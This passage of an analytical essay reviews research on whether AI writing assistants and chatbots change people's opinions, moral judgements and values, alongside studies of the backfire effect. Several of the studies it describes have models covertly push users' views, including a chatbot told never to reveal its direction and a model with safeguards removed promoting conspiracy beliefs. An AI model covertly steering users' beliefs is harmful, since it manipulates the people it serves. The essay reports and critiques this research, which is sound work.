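On average, at least 87% of the words in the participants' final emails came from the AI's draft. The experiment shows that people will send an email in a style that is foreign to them, at least when the email is imaginary, but not that they have come to prefer that style. The analysis also left out people who declined a draft. Only 64% of the Americans asked for both drafts, compared with 97% of the Japanese, and some who refused said they wanted to express how they really felt.

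Models can also alter opinions when people ask only for better prose. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines models that improve social media posts, a service LinkedIn already offers. In one of its examples, the model made most posts more favourable to the topic. But writers do not always follow the assistant. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether a model's biases pass to the people who write with it. It cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which stereotypes persisted in co-written stories even when the model suggested words that went against them.

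### From changed writing to changed values

Biased AI writing assistants change what people write more than what they think. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, each biased assistant shifted the views expressed in people's posts by a d of about 0.5, but shifted their answers in the later survey by only about 0.2. People can keep a suggested sentence because it is good enough, even if they don't quite believe it.

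None of these three studies tested whether AI changed people's values. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes to particular policies, which reveal little about a person's values, for the reasons Schwartz gives. Agarwal and colleagues gave their Indian and American writers a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire, but used it only to confirm that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of the ten values. They did not test whether writing with AI had changed anyone's answers. Sakai and colleagues did not measure the norms behind their participants' emails. They suggest a slower process, in which people who receive many AI-drafted emails gradually come to expect that style and then write in it themselves.

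Reactive writing suggests another way this influence could work. The mother opposes the phone ban because she thinks people should make their own choices. If the assistant keeps offering sentences about concentration and exam results, she may finish her email without mentioning freedom, even though she has read nothing against it. After hundreds of such emails, she might rank freedom lower among her values. Maio and Olson's finding that people's values changed when they analysed their reasons makes this a little more plausible. But no writing-assistant experiment described here has followed people for long enough to find out, or measured their values before and after.

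### Would people resist if they noticed?

The covert-influence view holds that people do not notice this kind of influence and that they would resist it if they did. The experiments support the first claim fairly well, but that support does not extend to the second, because people overlook many influences that would not bother them. A newspaper reader may not notice that the editor has put one story above another, and may not mind when someone points it out.

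Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the second claim in their second experiment. They warned some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately after they finished writing. They expected the warning to help, because people in the first experiment had mostly failed to recognise the bias, but it made no measurable difference. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "and nothing helped."

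If the influence depended on participants not knowing about the bias, telling them about it should have weakened the influence. If knowing about the bias aroused strong reactance, the warned participants should have moved less than the others, or even away from the AI's position. The result therefore counts against the covert-influence view's explanation of why the influence works, and it does not support the backlash view. It fits better with the idea that people move toward arguments they find reasonable, even when they know the source is biased.

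Supporters of the covert-influence view could reply that the warned participants still did not notice anything. A person can know that an assistant is biased in general and yet judge each of its sentences to be fair. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to the suggestion to work. Supporters of the backlash view could add that biased software poses little threat to anyone's freedom, and that people might react differently to a company that had set out to change their minds. The experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed the effect of a warning that removed a little of the influence, but probably not of one that removed most of it.

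Two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed pushed back. One thought the suggestions "skewed in its agenda" and began to argue against them in the essay. Another said of a suggestion that "it made me want to push back at it". Both writers already disagreed with the assistant's suggestions, and people argue with views they reject whether or not they feel pushed, so these responses may not be reactance, though they resemble it.

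Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, found that information about an AI can make people use it less. In their study, 149 Indians and Americans wrote with autocomplete. One group first saw a chart of the AI's answers to 15 questions about values and took 24% of their text from the AI, compared with 36% in a group that saw no chart. Two other groups answered the same questions before seeing a chart, which for one of them also showed their own answers beside the AI's. Neither used significantly less of the AI's text than the group that saw no chart.

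If recognising a clash of values provoked resistance, the side-by-side comparison should have had the largest effect. However, among everyone who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text. Gao and colleagues measured how much of the AI's text people used, not whether their opinions changed. In the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, even people who used none of the AI's text moved toward its position.

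## The view that people mostly move a little toward the arguments they hear

In the autocomplete experiments, people moved toward the assistant's position even after Williams-Ceci and colleagues had told them it was biased. On the modest-updating view, this is normal, because people give a reasonable argument some weight, though often less than it deserves. If so, an argument should influence people about as much whether or not they know who or what is trying to persuade them.

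The best argument for this view now comes from research on the backfire effect, in which a correction leaves people more convinced of a false claim. The effect was the best-known evidence against the view for several years, but researchers have since looked for it many times and rarely found it.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States government said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors never found the stockpiles, but many Americans went on believing in them. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested whether a correction in a news story would reduce this false belief. In autumn 2005, they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news report of a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students,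 chosen at random, also read a paragraph about an official finding that Iraq had no stockpiles and no active weapons programme when the invasion began. All the students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% agreed with the statement if they had read the uncorrected story and 13% if they had read the correction. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it.

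Nyhan and Reifler thought distrust of the media could not easily explain this, since conservatives who distrusted the report could have ignored the extra paragraph. They suggested instead that people argue in their heads against an unwelcome fact, and may end up with more reasons for their original belief than they started with. This explanation differs from Brehm's account of reactance because it requires only that readers dislike the fact, not that they feel pressured.

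The backfire effect was already inconsistent in the original paper. In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in a new study with 197 students, using a shorter article and a simpler statement. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It seemed to fail only among the eight conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem.

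The same students also read a correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. This correction did backfire, with agreement with the claim rising from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. Another correction, of the belief that Bush had banned stem cell research, which was more congenial to liberals, persuaded centrists and conservatives but hardly moved liberals. Labelling the articles as coming from Fox News or the *New York Times* made no detectable difference to any of these results.

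Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, counted two backfires in five experiments. The count appears to include a test of a claim from a Michael Moore film, which the 2010 paper mentions only in a footnote. The Iraq result was statistically significant, but it came from 33 conservatives divided between two groups. If three or four of those who read the correction had answered differently, the gap between the groups would almost have disappeared.

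### Larger searches for the effect

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter expected to find many more backfires than they did. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, they said they had planned to work out which issues caused backfires among liberals and which among conservatives. They ran experiments during the presidential primaries, chose the most controversial politicians they could find and corrected claims from participants' own side. An early version of their study covered 36 topics and 8,100 people. Only the question about weapons in Iraq produced a backfire, and it disappeared when they worded the question more simply.

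The final version covered 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 people. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes the results. Corrections moved liberals toward the facts by a statistically significant amount on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Corrections did not backfire on any issue in any of the three groups.

People were still partisan, and Wood told Poynter that they were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. But they moved in the same direction, and partisanship mostly affected how far. The modest-updating view predicts this, since it holds that people discount unwelcome evidence without turning against it.

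The participants were mainly online workers paid to answer surveys, who may be more attentive or more obliging than most people. Mind Hacks adds that the study cannot show that backfire never happens, especially for other attitudes or in other countries. Still, Wood and Porter used the same kind of material as the original study and a far larger sample. *Processing political misinformation* found a similar result with claims made by Donald Trump. In both of its experiments, people who read an explanation of why a claim was false believed it less afterward.

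Vaccines seemed another likely topic for reversals, since worried parents have strong reasons to reject reassurance. *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) found that 43% of the American public believed the flu vaccine could cause flu. Reading a correction adapted from a government website reduced that belief and made people less concerned about the vaccine's safety, but people who were very worried about side effects became less willing to be vaccinated. Their factual belief had still moved toward the correction, so this was strictly a boomerang in intention, not a backfire effect. *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the correction as part of a larger survey about flu vaccines and did not reproduce the reversal.

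These failures are strong evidence against the idea that people's views move the opposite way whenever a fact is unwelcome, but they are weaker evidence against reactance. Fact-checkers tell readers that a claim is false, but seldom that they must agree, and readers can easily stop reading. Someone could therefore accept everything Wood and Porter found and still expect people to resist an order, or a company that had secretly manipulated them.

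### Corrections that repeat the falsehood

Conservatives who reject a report about Iraq are an example of what researchers call a worldview backfire effect, in which people defend a belief that matters to them. A familiarity backfire effect would instead occur because people are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before, whether or not it is true, and a correction usually repeats the claim it denies. A parent who reads "vaccines do not cause autism" might later remember vaccines and autism together but forget the "not". This kind of backfire requires no motive to resist, so we would learn little about reactance from it even if it were common.

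Some of the best evidence for the backfire effect came from a 2017 experiment on 120 people by Pluviano and colleagues. A leaflet that set vaccine myths beside the facts appeared to increase belief in the myths a week later. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the experiment with 380 people in the United Kingdom. One group read the myths and facts, and another read only the myths, labelled as myths. Other groups saw a diagram comparing the risks of disease and vaccination, photographs of sick children, or unrelated health care advice.

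None of the corrections left people with stronger misconceptions than the unrelated advice did, either immediately or a week later. This was true even of the myths-only leaflet, which should have been the most likely to backfire because it repeated the false claims and gave readers little else to remember. It was also true among the third of participants who were most suspicious of vaccines and for whom the subject was most personal. Only the leaflet with both myths and facts clearly reduced misconceptions.

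Claims that people have never heard before could be an exception, since a correction may introduce people to them. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports a small familiarity backfire in its first experiment, and its second experiment was designed to reproduce that effect. Across all the experiments, people who saw corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not believe those claims more than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

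A correction might also make people doubt it if it seems out of place. If a school announced, without being asked, that its headteacher was not under investigation, parents would wonder why it had brought the matter up. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* suggests that this kind of oddness may explain why one earlier team found a backfire effect and others did not, but its experiments did not test the explanation directly. The parents would be making a sensible guess about the school's reasons for speaking, which is different from reactance or a memory error.

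### How unreliable questions create apparent reversals

Some people report believing a claim more after reading a correction. This doesn't show that the correction backfired for them, because survey answers vary by chance, and some would rise even if the correction had helped everyone.

Suppose a rumour says that the school has already bought lockable phone pouches. Parents rate how likely it is to be true from 0 to 10. Every parent's real belief is 5, and it falls to 4 after the school denies the rumour. But parents don't mark the scale perfectly. On a clear question, each answer is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. On a vague question, the errors are two points instead of one. If a researcher counts any rise of at least two points as a reversal, the results look like this.

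| Question | "Reversals" among parents who read the denial | "Reversals" among parents who read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 11% |
| Vague | 11% | 33% |

On the vague question, one parent in nine answers 3 before reading the denial and 6 after it. These parents seem to resent being corrected, although the denial persuaded them as much as anyone else. Even more of the parents who read nothing appear to reverse, so a reversal isn't good evidence that the denial backfired.

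*Correcting vaccine misinformation* found that 20% of people who read unrelated advice expressed stronger misconceptions immediately afterwards than at the start, compared with 5% of those who read myths and facts about vaccines.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether noise could explain which corrections seem to backfire. In two experiments, they asked 388 and 532 Americans to rate their belief in 21 false claims, including one that Marmite is made mainly of meat. Some read a correction after each claim and others did not. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by two points or more for about 13% of the people who had read corrections and 24% of those who had not. No claim in either experiment had significantly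 more of these rises with a correction than without one.

The researchers then estimated how reliable each question was, meaning how closely people's two answers agreed when they had seen no correction. The less reliable the question, the more often its correction seemed to backfire. The correlation was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so differences in reliability accounted for roughly 37% and 53% of the variation between claims.

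The explanations based on worldview fit the data much less well. Corrections of claims that people considered important backfired no more often than other corrections. Corrections of claims that people strongly believed at the outset backfired less often, if anything, as regression to the mean would predict. Corrections of new claims did seem to backfire more, but people also answered questions about those claims less reliably, so it is hard to tell whether the novelty of the claims or the unreliability of the answers was responsible.

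A well-written question can still have low reliability, because some people have no settled opinion about a topic such as Marmite or testosterone treatment and make one up each time someone asks. The same is probably true of many policy questions that researchers use to test persuasive chatbots.

Noise cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's Iraq result in the same way, because they compared separate groups that each answered once, and random errors should affect both groups alike. But noise makes small groups differ more by chance, and dividing people by ideology or by how much they care about an issue gives researchers several opportunities to find such a difference. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, worldview backfires have appeared only in analyses of subgroups, and the subgroups have varied between studies. An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that 81% of reported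 backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question.

### Why false beliefs last without a backfire

Many false beliefs survive, even if people usually accept corrections. In 2015, twelve years after the invasion of Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that troops had found weapons of mass destruction there. Nyhan now considers the backfire effect "extremely rare in practice" and disagrees with the journalists who have often used it to explain such figures.

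In his account, corrections have a modest effect that fades, while politicians and news outlets keep repeating the false claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Most people also never see the correction for a false claim they have read. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

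People can also accept a fact but change how they interpret it. They might agree that crime has fallen but credit a different politician, or say that they don't trust the figures. Two people who respond to evidence in the same way can still disagree. If the mother starts at 40 on the phone ban and her neighbour at 70, and the same study moves each of them up by six points, they finish at 46 and 76, still 30 points apart. An observer who saw only the gap might conclude that the study had moved neither of them.

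A dispute over corrections of scientific misinformation shows how a partial success can look like a failure. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin, combined 205 results from 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation did not succeed on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this finding came from pooling two different effects. The average they quote, from a slightly larger set of results, is d = 0.11, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

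Suppose parents who never hear the rumour about the phone pouches rate its truth at 20 out of 100, those who hear it rate it at 60, and those who hear it and then read a denial rate it at 40. The denial has removed 20 of the 40 points that the rumour added. Chan and Albarracin counted the reduction as positive and the remainder as negative, then averaged the two. Here the average is zero, even though the denial undid half of the rumour's effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, compares this to a dieter who hoped to lose ten pounds, lost five, and averaged the five lost with the five not lost to conclude that the diet had done nothing.

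In a reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections beat misinformation. Only 28% of the experiments reported both the effect of corrections and the effect of lingering misinformation. Experiments on corrections seemed to be missing some unsuccessful results, and experiments on lingering misinformation seemed to be missing cases in which little of it lingered, so combining the two gave a more balanced set.

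That is a fair reason to distrust either figure on its own, but the combined figure can't show whether a correction caused a backlash. Chan and Albarracin describe a negative result as a backfire, but the result can be negative even when people move toward the truth. If the denial had lowered parents' belief from 60 to 50, for example, it would have removed 10 points and left 30, and the average would be −10.

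In Chan and Albarracin's data, corrections had an average effect of d = 0.39 compared with receiving the misinformation and no correction. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about ten points. The true figure is lower if journals have published too few studies in which corrections failed. Butler and colleagues count 18 of 52 papers citing the 2023 paper that used it as evidence that corrections do not work, while Chan and Albarracin accept only six. Both sides accept that corrections usually help but seldom remove a false belief entirely, which is close to what the modest-updating view predicts.

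### A month of the other side's posts

The result hardest to reconcile with the modest-updating view comes from a field experiment on Twitter. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), Christopher Bail and colleagues recruited about 1,650 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and paid a random portion of them to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side of American politics. Participants answered ten questions about their general political outlook before and after the month.

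Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative than Republicans in the control group. The estimated difference was about 0.1 standard deviations across all Republicans invited to follow the account, and about 0.6 among those who followed it most faithfully. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but chance could explain the change.

This was a randomised experiment with a control group, so noisy answers alone would not produce the difference. It also lasted much longer than a survey in which people read one article, so it is a better model of living with a persuasive system every day. Supporters of the modest-updating view can answer that the accounts delivered political messages from opponents, many of which were written for people who already agreed. Participants may have heard few good arguments and many irritating ones. Identity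 defence could explain a shift away from such messages. Reactance is less likely, because participants had agreed to follow the account and knew they could stop.

In 2021 the economist Ro'ee Levy reported another large field experiment, which did not find the same reversal. He offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Reading news from the other side did not detectably change people's political opinions, though it made them a little less hostile to the opposing party. The results may differ from Bail's because news articles provoke people less than politicians' posts do. Guess and Coppock's survey experiments, which found no backlash, also resemble Levy's experiment more than Bail's.

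The Republican result should therefore limit the modest-updating view without overturning it. People who usually move toward the arguments they hear may still move the other way when they see a steady stream of messages they associate with an opponent. An AI system could supply either the arguments or the stream of messages, depending on its owner's instructions.

### Conversations with AI about beliefs people care about

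Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a particular person's objection. If people held an important belief more strongly whenever someone challenged it, that should be easy to see in these conversations.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, which would take someone from 80 out of 100 to about 64. It fell even among people who said the theory was important to their view of the world.

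Later experiments support the main result and help to explain it. Boissin and colleagues (2025) repeated the method with 955 people, some of whom discussed other poorly supported beliefs instead of conspiracy theories. Participants became less confident in both kinds of belief. In follow-up work, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence.

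People also move toward false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and another group of colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that people were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. This fits the modest-updating view well, because the view is about how people respond to arguments that seem good to them, and false arguments can seem good.

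Changing people's support for a political candidate is a harder test, since that support is often part of belonging to a group. Hause Lin and colleagues studied this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In each experiment, voters rated the leading candidates before and after a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had instructed the model to promote one of those candidates, be polite, acknowledge the voter's views and use evidence.

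| Election | Participants | Average movement of opponents toward the AI's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points (AI for Kamala Harris); 1.5 points (AI for Donald Trump) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The scale ran from 0 to 100, so an American who strongly preferred Trump remained a Trump supporter after a four-point move. The effect was still several times larger than the one those researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier American campaigns. Voters in Canada and Poland may have moved more because they had heard less about the candidates or had less fixed views of them, though the experiments were not designed to test this. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that people moved toward the AI's position in much larger experiments on political issues in Britain.

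Opponents did not, on average, move away from the AI's candidate in any of the three countries. Some individuals probably did, but the average doesn't show how many, and counting everyone whose rating fell would include many people who had only marked the scale carelessly. To establish that the AI's arguments backfired with a minority, researchers would have to show that more people's ratings fell sharply after arguing with the AI than after an unrelated conversation, and preferably that the same kinds of people reacted this way in a second experiment.

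These models were also unusually easy to listen to, because they did not insult anyone or order people to change their minds, and the participants had volunteered for a conversation they could leave. Brehm's theory predicts little reactance in these conditions. The results show that disagreeing with people about something important does not by itself move them further from the view being argued for. People might respond less calmly to a chatbot that nagged them, or to learning that one they trusted had secretly been set up to help a candidate.

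### From facts to values

Most of this evidence concerns facts, policies and candidates rather than values. A fact-check can't show that the mother is mistaken to care more about freedom than about obedience.

The correction studies suggest that people change their attitudes less readily than their factual beliefs. Wood and Porter's participants accepted the facts, but Porter told Poynter that he and Wood had no evidence of any later effect on participants' policy attitudes. In the British vaccine experiment, the leaflet with myths and facts reduced misconceptions without making people less hesitant about vaccination. The worried participants in the flu study believed the myth less but became less willing to be vaccinated. If attitudes can stay the same, or even move the other way, when the beliefs behind them change, values may be even harder to change.

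The role of evidence in the AI experiments makes it harder to apply their results to values. If Costello's chatbot persuaded people mainly with facts about what had happened, it might be much less persuasive to someone who agreed on the facts but ranked loyalty above fairness. A chatbot could still describe cases in which two values conflict and ask which one the person would give up. Maio and Olson's finding about people who analysed their reasons is some evidence that this could work.

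Of the experiments described here, Bail's came closest to measuring people's general outlook, though it did not measure how they rank their values. The Republicans in it moved away from the views they were shown. One experiment cannot establish that people resist arguments about broad commitments more than arguments about facts, especially when the messages came from political opponents. But the result is a reason not to assume that someone whose view of a candidate shifts by four or ten points will shift proportionately on what a good life requires.

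## Whether AI conversations change values, and for how long

Researchers can find out whether AI changes people's values by measuring those values before and after a conversation. Most have measured something easier, such as how people judge a particular wrongdoing or whether they sign a petition. Those judgments and actions can change for many reasons, including chance, even when people's values stay the same.

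### How psychologists measure values

The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to form their own opinions. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me". The descriptions cover 19 values, because Schwartz and his colleagues split his original ten into narrower ones.

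Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from their score on each value. Suppose the mother gives most descriptions a 5 and those about independence a 6, while her neighbour gives most a 3 and those about independence a 4. The neighbour gives lower ratings overall, but the two women have the same priorities, since each puts independence about one point above her own average.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They matched items from an older questionnaire to nine of Schwartz's values and compared each person's ranking of those values at the start and end of the study. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. It was 0.64 among baby boomers and 0.48 among the youngest group, whose average age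 was 21 when the study began.

Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who cared more than others about a value still did so later. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.44 over the 12 years. Between consecutive surveys it was about 0.53, and it was hardly higher when the surveys were one year apart than when they were three years apart. If people's values had been changing steadily, the correlation should have been clearly lower over the longer gap. Much of the apparent change is therefore probably measurement error, which researchers have to rule out before concluding that a chatbot changed anyone's values.

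### Moral judgements pushed toward the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong eight one-sentence scenarios. In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and gave both ratings again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the same scenarios once more.

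For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating of how immoral it was. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for example by bringing up the pressure the wrongdoer had been under, and for strictness if the rating was below 5, for example by bringing up harm the wrongdoer could have foreseen. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four scenarios, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

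Only 26 of the people who completed the follow-up had talked to the chatbot about an act it tried to persuade them to judge more strictly. Their average ratings of immorality were as follows.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatted about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

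The chatbot's rule was to push high ratings down and low ratings up. This is a problem because regression to the mean would have tended to move them the same way without the chatbot.

Suppose 90 students all have a settled opinion of 5 about the teacher with the ruler, but on any given day a third of them answer 3, a third answer 5 and a third answer 7. Two weeks later, the 30 who answered 7 on the first day split evenly among the same three answers, so their average has fallen to 5. The average of the 30 who first answered 3 has risen to 5, and the average for all 90 students is still 5. If a chatbot had argued with both groups in between, it would seem to have moved each of them by two points, even if it had changed nobody's opinion.

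Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression can look like conformity. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that a group's average rating was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, their ratings had moved toward the averages they had never seen. The computer had tended to set these averages below high ratings and above low ones, so regression to the mean moved the second ratings toward them. The effect disappeared when Yu and Chen compared faces that had started with similar ratings.

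Regression toward the mean can also occur alongside real influence. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar experiment with 54 women but showed the group's ratings to only half of them. Both halves moved toward the group, and those who saw its ratings moved further.

Teng and colleagues' main comparison does not solve the problem, because their control ratings include both high and low ones, so any rises and falls cancel out, as they do among the 90 students. The researchers therefore ran a supplementary analysis that separated the control ratings above 5 from those below it. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had argued against did. The immediate effect is probably real, though the evidence is weak when the chatbot argued for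 leniency, because the difference from the controls only just reached statistical significance.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the two weeks, the control ratings above 5 fell although nobody had argued against them, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between persuasion and no persuasion was shrinking. To find out how much of the difference remained, they would have to compare the total change from the first rating to the last with the change in control ratings that started at the same level. Their supplementary analysis covers the five minutes and the two weeks only separately.

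A study with no persuasion at all gives a rough idea of how much regression to expect. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, and to judge them again about a week later. People changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, which implies that a rating's distance from the average should shrink by about a third. If the same were true in Hong Kong, where the control ratings averaged 5.40, the high ratings would have fallen from 7.49 without any help from the chatbot to

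5.40 + 0.66 × (7.49 − 5.40) ≈ 6.78

The actual average after two weeks was 6.97, so regression could explain the entire fall. By the same calculation, regression would have raised the low ratings from 3.19 to about 3.94, which accounts for only half of their actual rise to 4.67. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different scenarios and different people, but they suggest that some of the push toward strictness may have lasted, and that the push toward leniency may not have.

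Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew over the two weeks, with the largest effect size rising from about 1.6 to more than 2. But the difference between the two later ratings was not statistically significant in either direction, and regression to the mean would make the chatbot look more successful over time.

The immediate effect may not have required persuasion either. Someone who spends five minutes thinking about a teacher's motives and a student's sore hand may end up with a more moderate opinion whichever view the chatbot favors. The control conversations about cats and dogs cannot rule this out. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every rating would have been a better test of persuasion, because the chatbot would sometimes have had to push people away from the middle.

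Participants' views on punishment barely changed, though they probably should have if the participants had changed their general standards. When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not fall significantly. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then to 4.25, but only the last figure was significantly higher than the first. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to change judgements of immorality, and that people may decide on punishment separately. That is reasonable, but it makes it seem more likely that participants changed their answer to one question than that they changed a value.

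The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they liked the persuasive and control chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. This is weak evidence, because people can like someone who is obviously arguing with them, and it is unclear what "convincing" means for a conversation about cats. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

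### Chatbots that argue for a moral principle

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the main problem with the Hong Kong study by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. The researchers built two chatbots from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, which holds that people must follow certain moral rules even when breaking them would do more good. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

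In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a greater good. In the other ten, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so it is wrong under both theories.

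Having both types of dilemma allowed the researchers to calculate separate scores for the two ways of thinking. Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten dilemmas where it does little good, and in six of the ten where it does a lot. Her utilitarian score is the difference that the consequences make to her answers:

0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

Her deontological score is how often she rejects harm when the consequences do not settle the matter for her:

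0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.86

Lyu and colleagues report the scores in standardised form, so one point in this table is roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

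Each chatbot raised scores for the moral view it argued for and barely changed scores for the other. After two weeks, about 70% of the rise in deontological scores and 80% of the rise in utilitarian scores remained. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, since participants were assigned to the two groups at random and the groups started with nearly the same scores. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian effect lasts longer, since only the deontological scores fell significantly between the last two tests. But the deontological scores fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian scores by 0.16, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

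This is much better evidence of a lasting change than the Hong Kong study's. Its main weakness is that the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so a participant who had decided with the chatbot's help that an act was wrong might simply have remembered her decision. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this, and infer that people had internalised the arguments. Testing participants on new dilemmas would have shown whether they had adopted a principle or only remembered their earlier answers.

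Their second experiment partly tested this. It had 274 American participants, including a control group who judged the dilemmas without AI. Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss, such as abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by about 0.6 compared with the control group. The researchers estimate that this rise reduced agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot.

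These estimates come from a mediation analysis, which tries to trace an effect through an intermediate step. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to chatbots but could not do the same with deontological scores, so part of the link between those scores and views on the policies may exist because people who were already strict about moral rules also disliked the policies. The policies also have little in common politically. People who became warier of both abortion rights and gun restrictions may have become more cautious about new laws in general, which is close to what the researchers predicted. The study asked about the policies in the same session as the dilemmas, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

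### A values questionnaire after a conversation with AI

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured general values with Schwartz's questionnaire. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas that people had posted online, one of which was whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner preferred to stay. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of the questionnaire. Participants worked without AI on the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think but not to recommend anything.

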